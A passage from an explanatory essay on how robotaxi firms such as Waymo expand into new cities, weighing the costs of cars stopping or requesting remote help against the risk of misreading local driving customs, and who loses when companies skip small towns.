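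Waymo follows similar steps elsewhere. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* reported in August 2026 that the company would begin by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. Early that year, Waymo announced that it intended to start a driverless service in London by the fourth quarter, according to The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis*.

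These steps are consistent with the threshold rule, but outsiders can't check whether Waymo applies anything like it. None of these reports states how many mismatches with local practice would be too many, or whether the company counts them separately from safety errors. Entering one city at a time also treats each city as one population, which works for which side of the road to drive on but less well for customs that vary between a business district and a street with a primary school.

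### The case against abstaining

When a car stops because it is unsure, drivers behind it may brake late or swerve, and it may block an ambulance. The draft UN rules also forbid systems from disrupting traffic unreasonably. In April 2026 Britain proposed wording, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, to clarify that ordinary manoeuvres such as waiting to turn across oncoming traffic are allowed even though others have to adapt. Stopping at every doubtful crossing is much harder to defend. The rules call the safe state that a system falls back to a "mitigated risk condition". A British paper from September listed open questions about this state, including what the car must do after it has stopped.

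Asking for help fails in a different way, because many cars can need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stood still at junctions. Waymo said that its cars usually handle dark signals themselves but sometimes ask for confirmation, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. As an invented example, if each of 100 cars asks once every two hours, there are 50 requests an hour. One person can answer 120 an hour if each answer takes 30 seconds. If a new situation makes every car ask every four minutes, there are 1,500 requests an hour, enough to occupy 13 people. An unfamiliar norm would cause a similar surge, because it affects every car that enters the town.

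The threshold should account for these losses. If the loss from halting is 20 rather than 5, the car should act on its learned norm whenever the chance of a mismatch is below 20 per cent. An engineer who counts only the accidents that a mismatch might cause will make the car stop far too often.

People also manage without abstaining. A driver from Strasbourg can rent a car in Nagoya and learn the customs by watching other drivers and getting the occasional honk. If a competent human driver is the standard, requiring 59 clean observations of a machine seems excessive. But a tourist makes a mistake once or twice, while a fleet repeats it at every crossing until someone changes the software. Most tourists also notice a honk and wonder what they did wrong. LLaDA, the system that reads the driving handbook, could do this only after someone had described the honk to it.

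People who can't drive, perhaps because they are blind or old, may gain the most from robotaxis, but they get no benefit if a company stays out of their town. A company that considers only its own interests will count the lost fares but not the trips that residents couldn't make, so it will stay out of more places than it should. Small towns and poor regions are the most likely to be left out, because a company earns little there and has few recordings of how people drive. If it stays away, it won't get any more recordings, so the shortage will continue.

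Developers can avoid the trap where someone pays for supervised tests, as Waymo and its partners do in Tokyo. Testing 20 norms with 59 observations each takes only about 1,200 situations, which a few cars with local drivers could probably encounter within weeks if the situations are common. Finding enough rare situations, and residents to judge them all, would take longer. A city that wants the service could share the work by recording its own crossings and asking residents, including pedestrians, what they expect of a car there.
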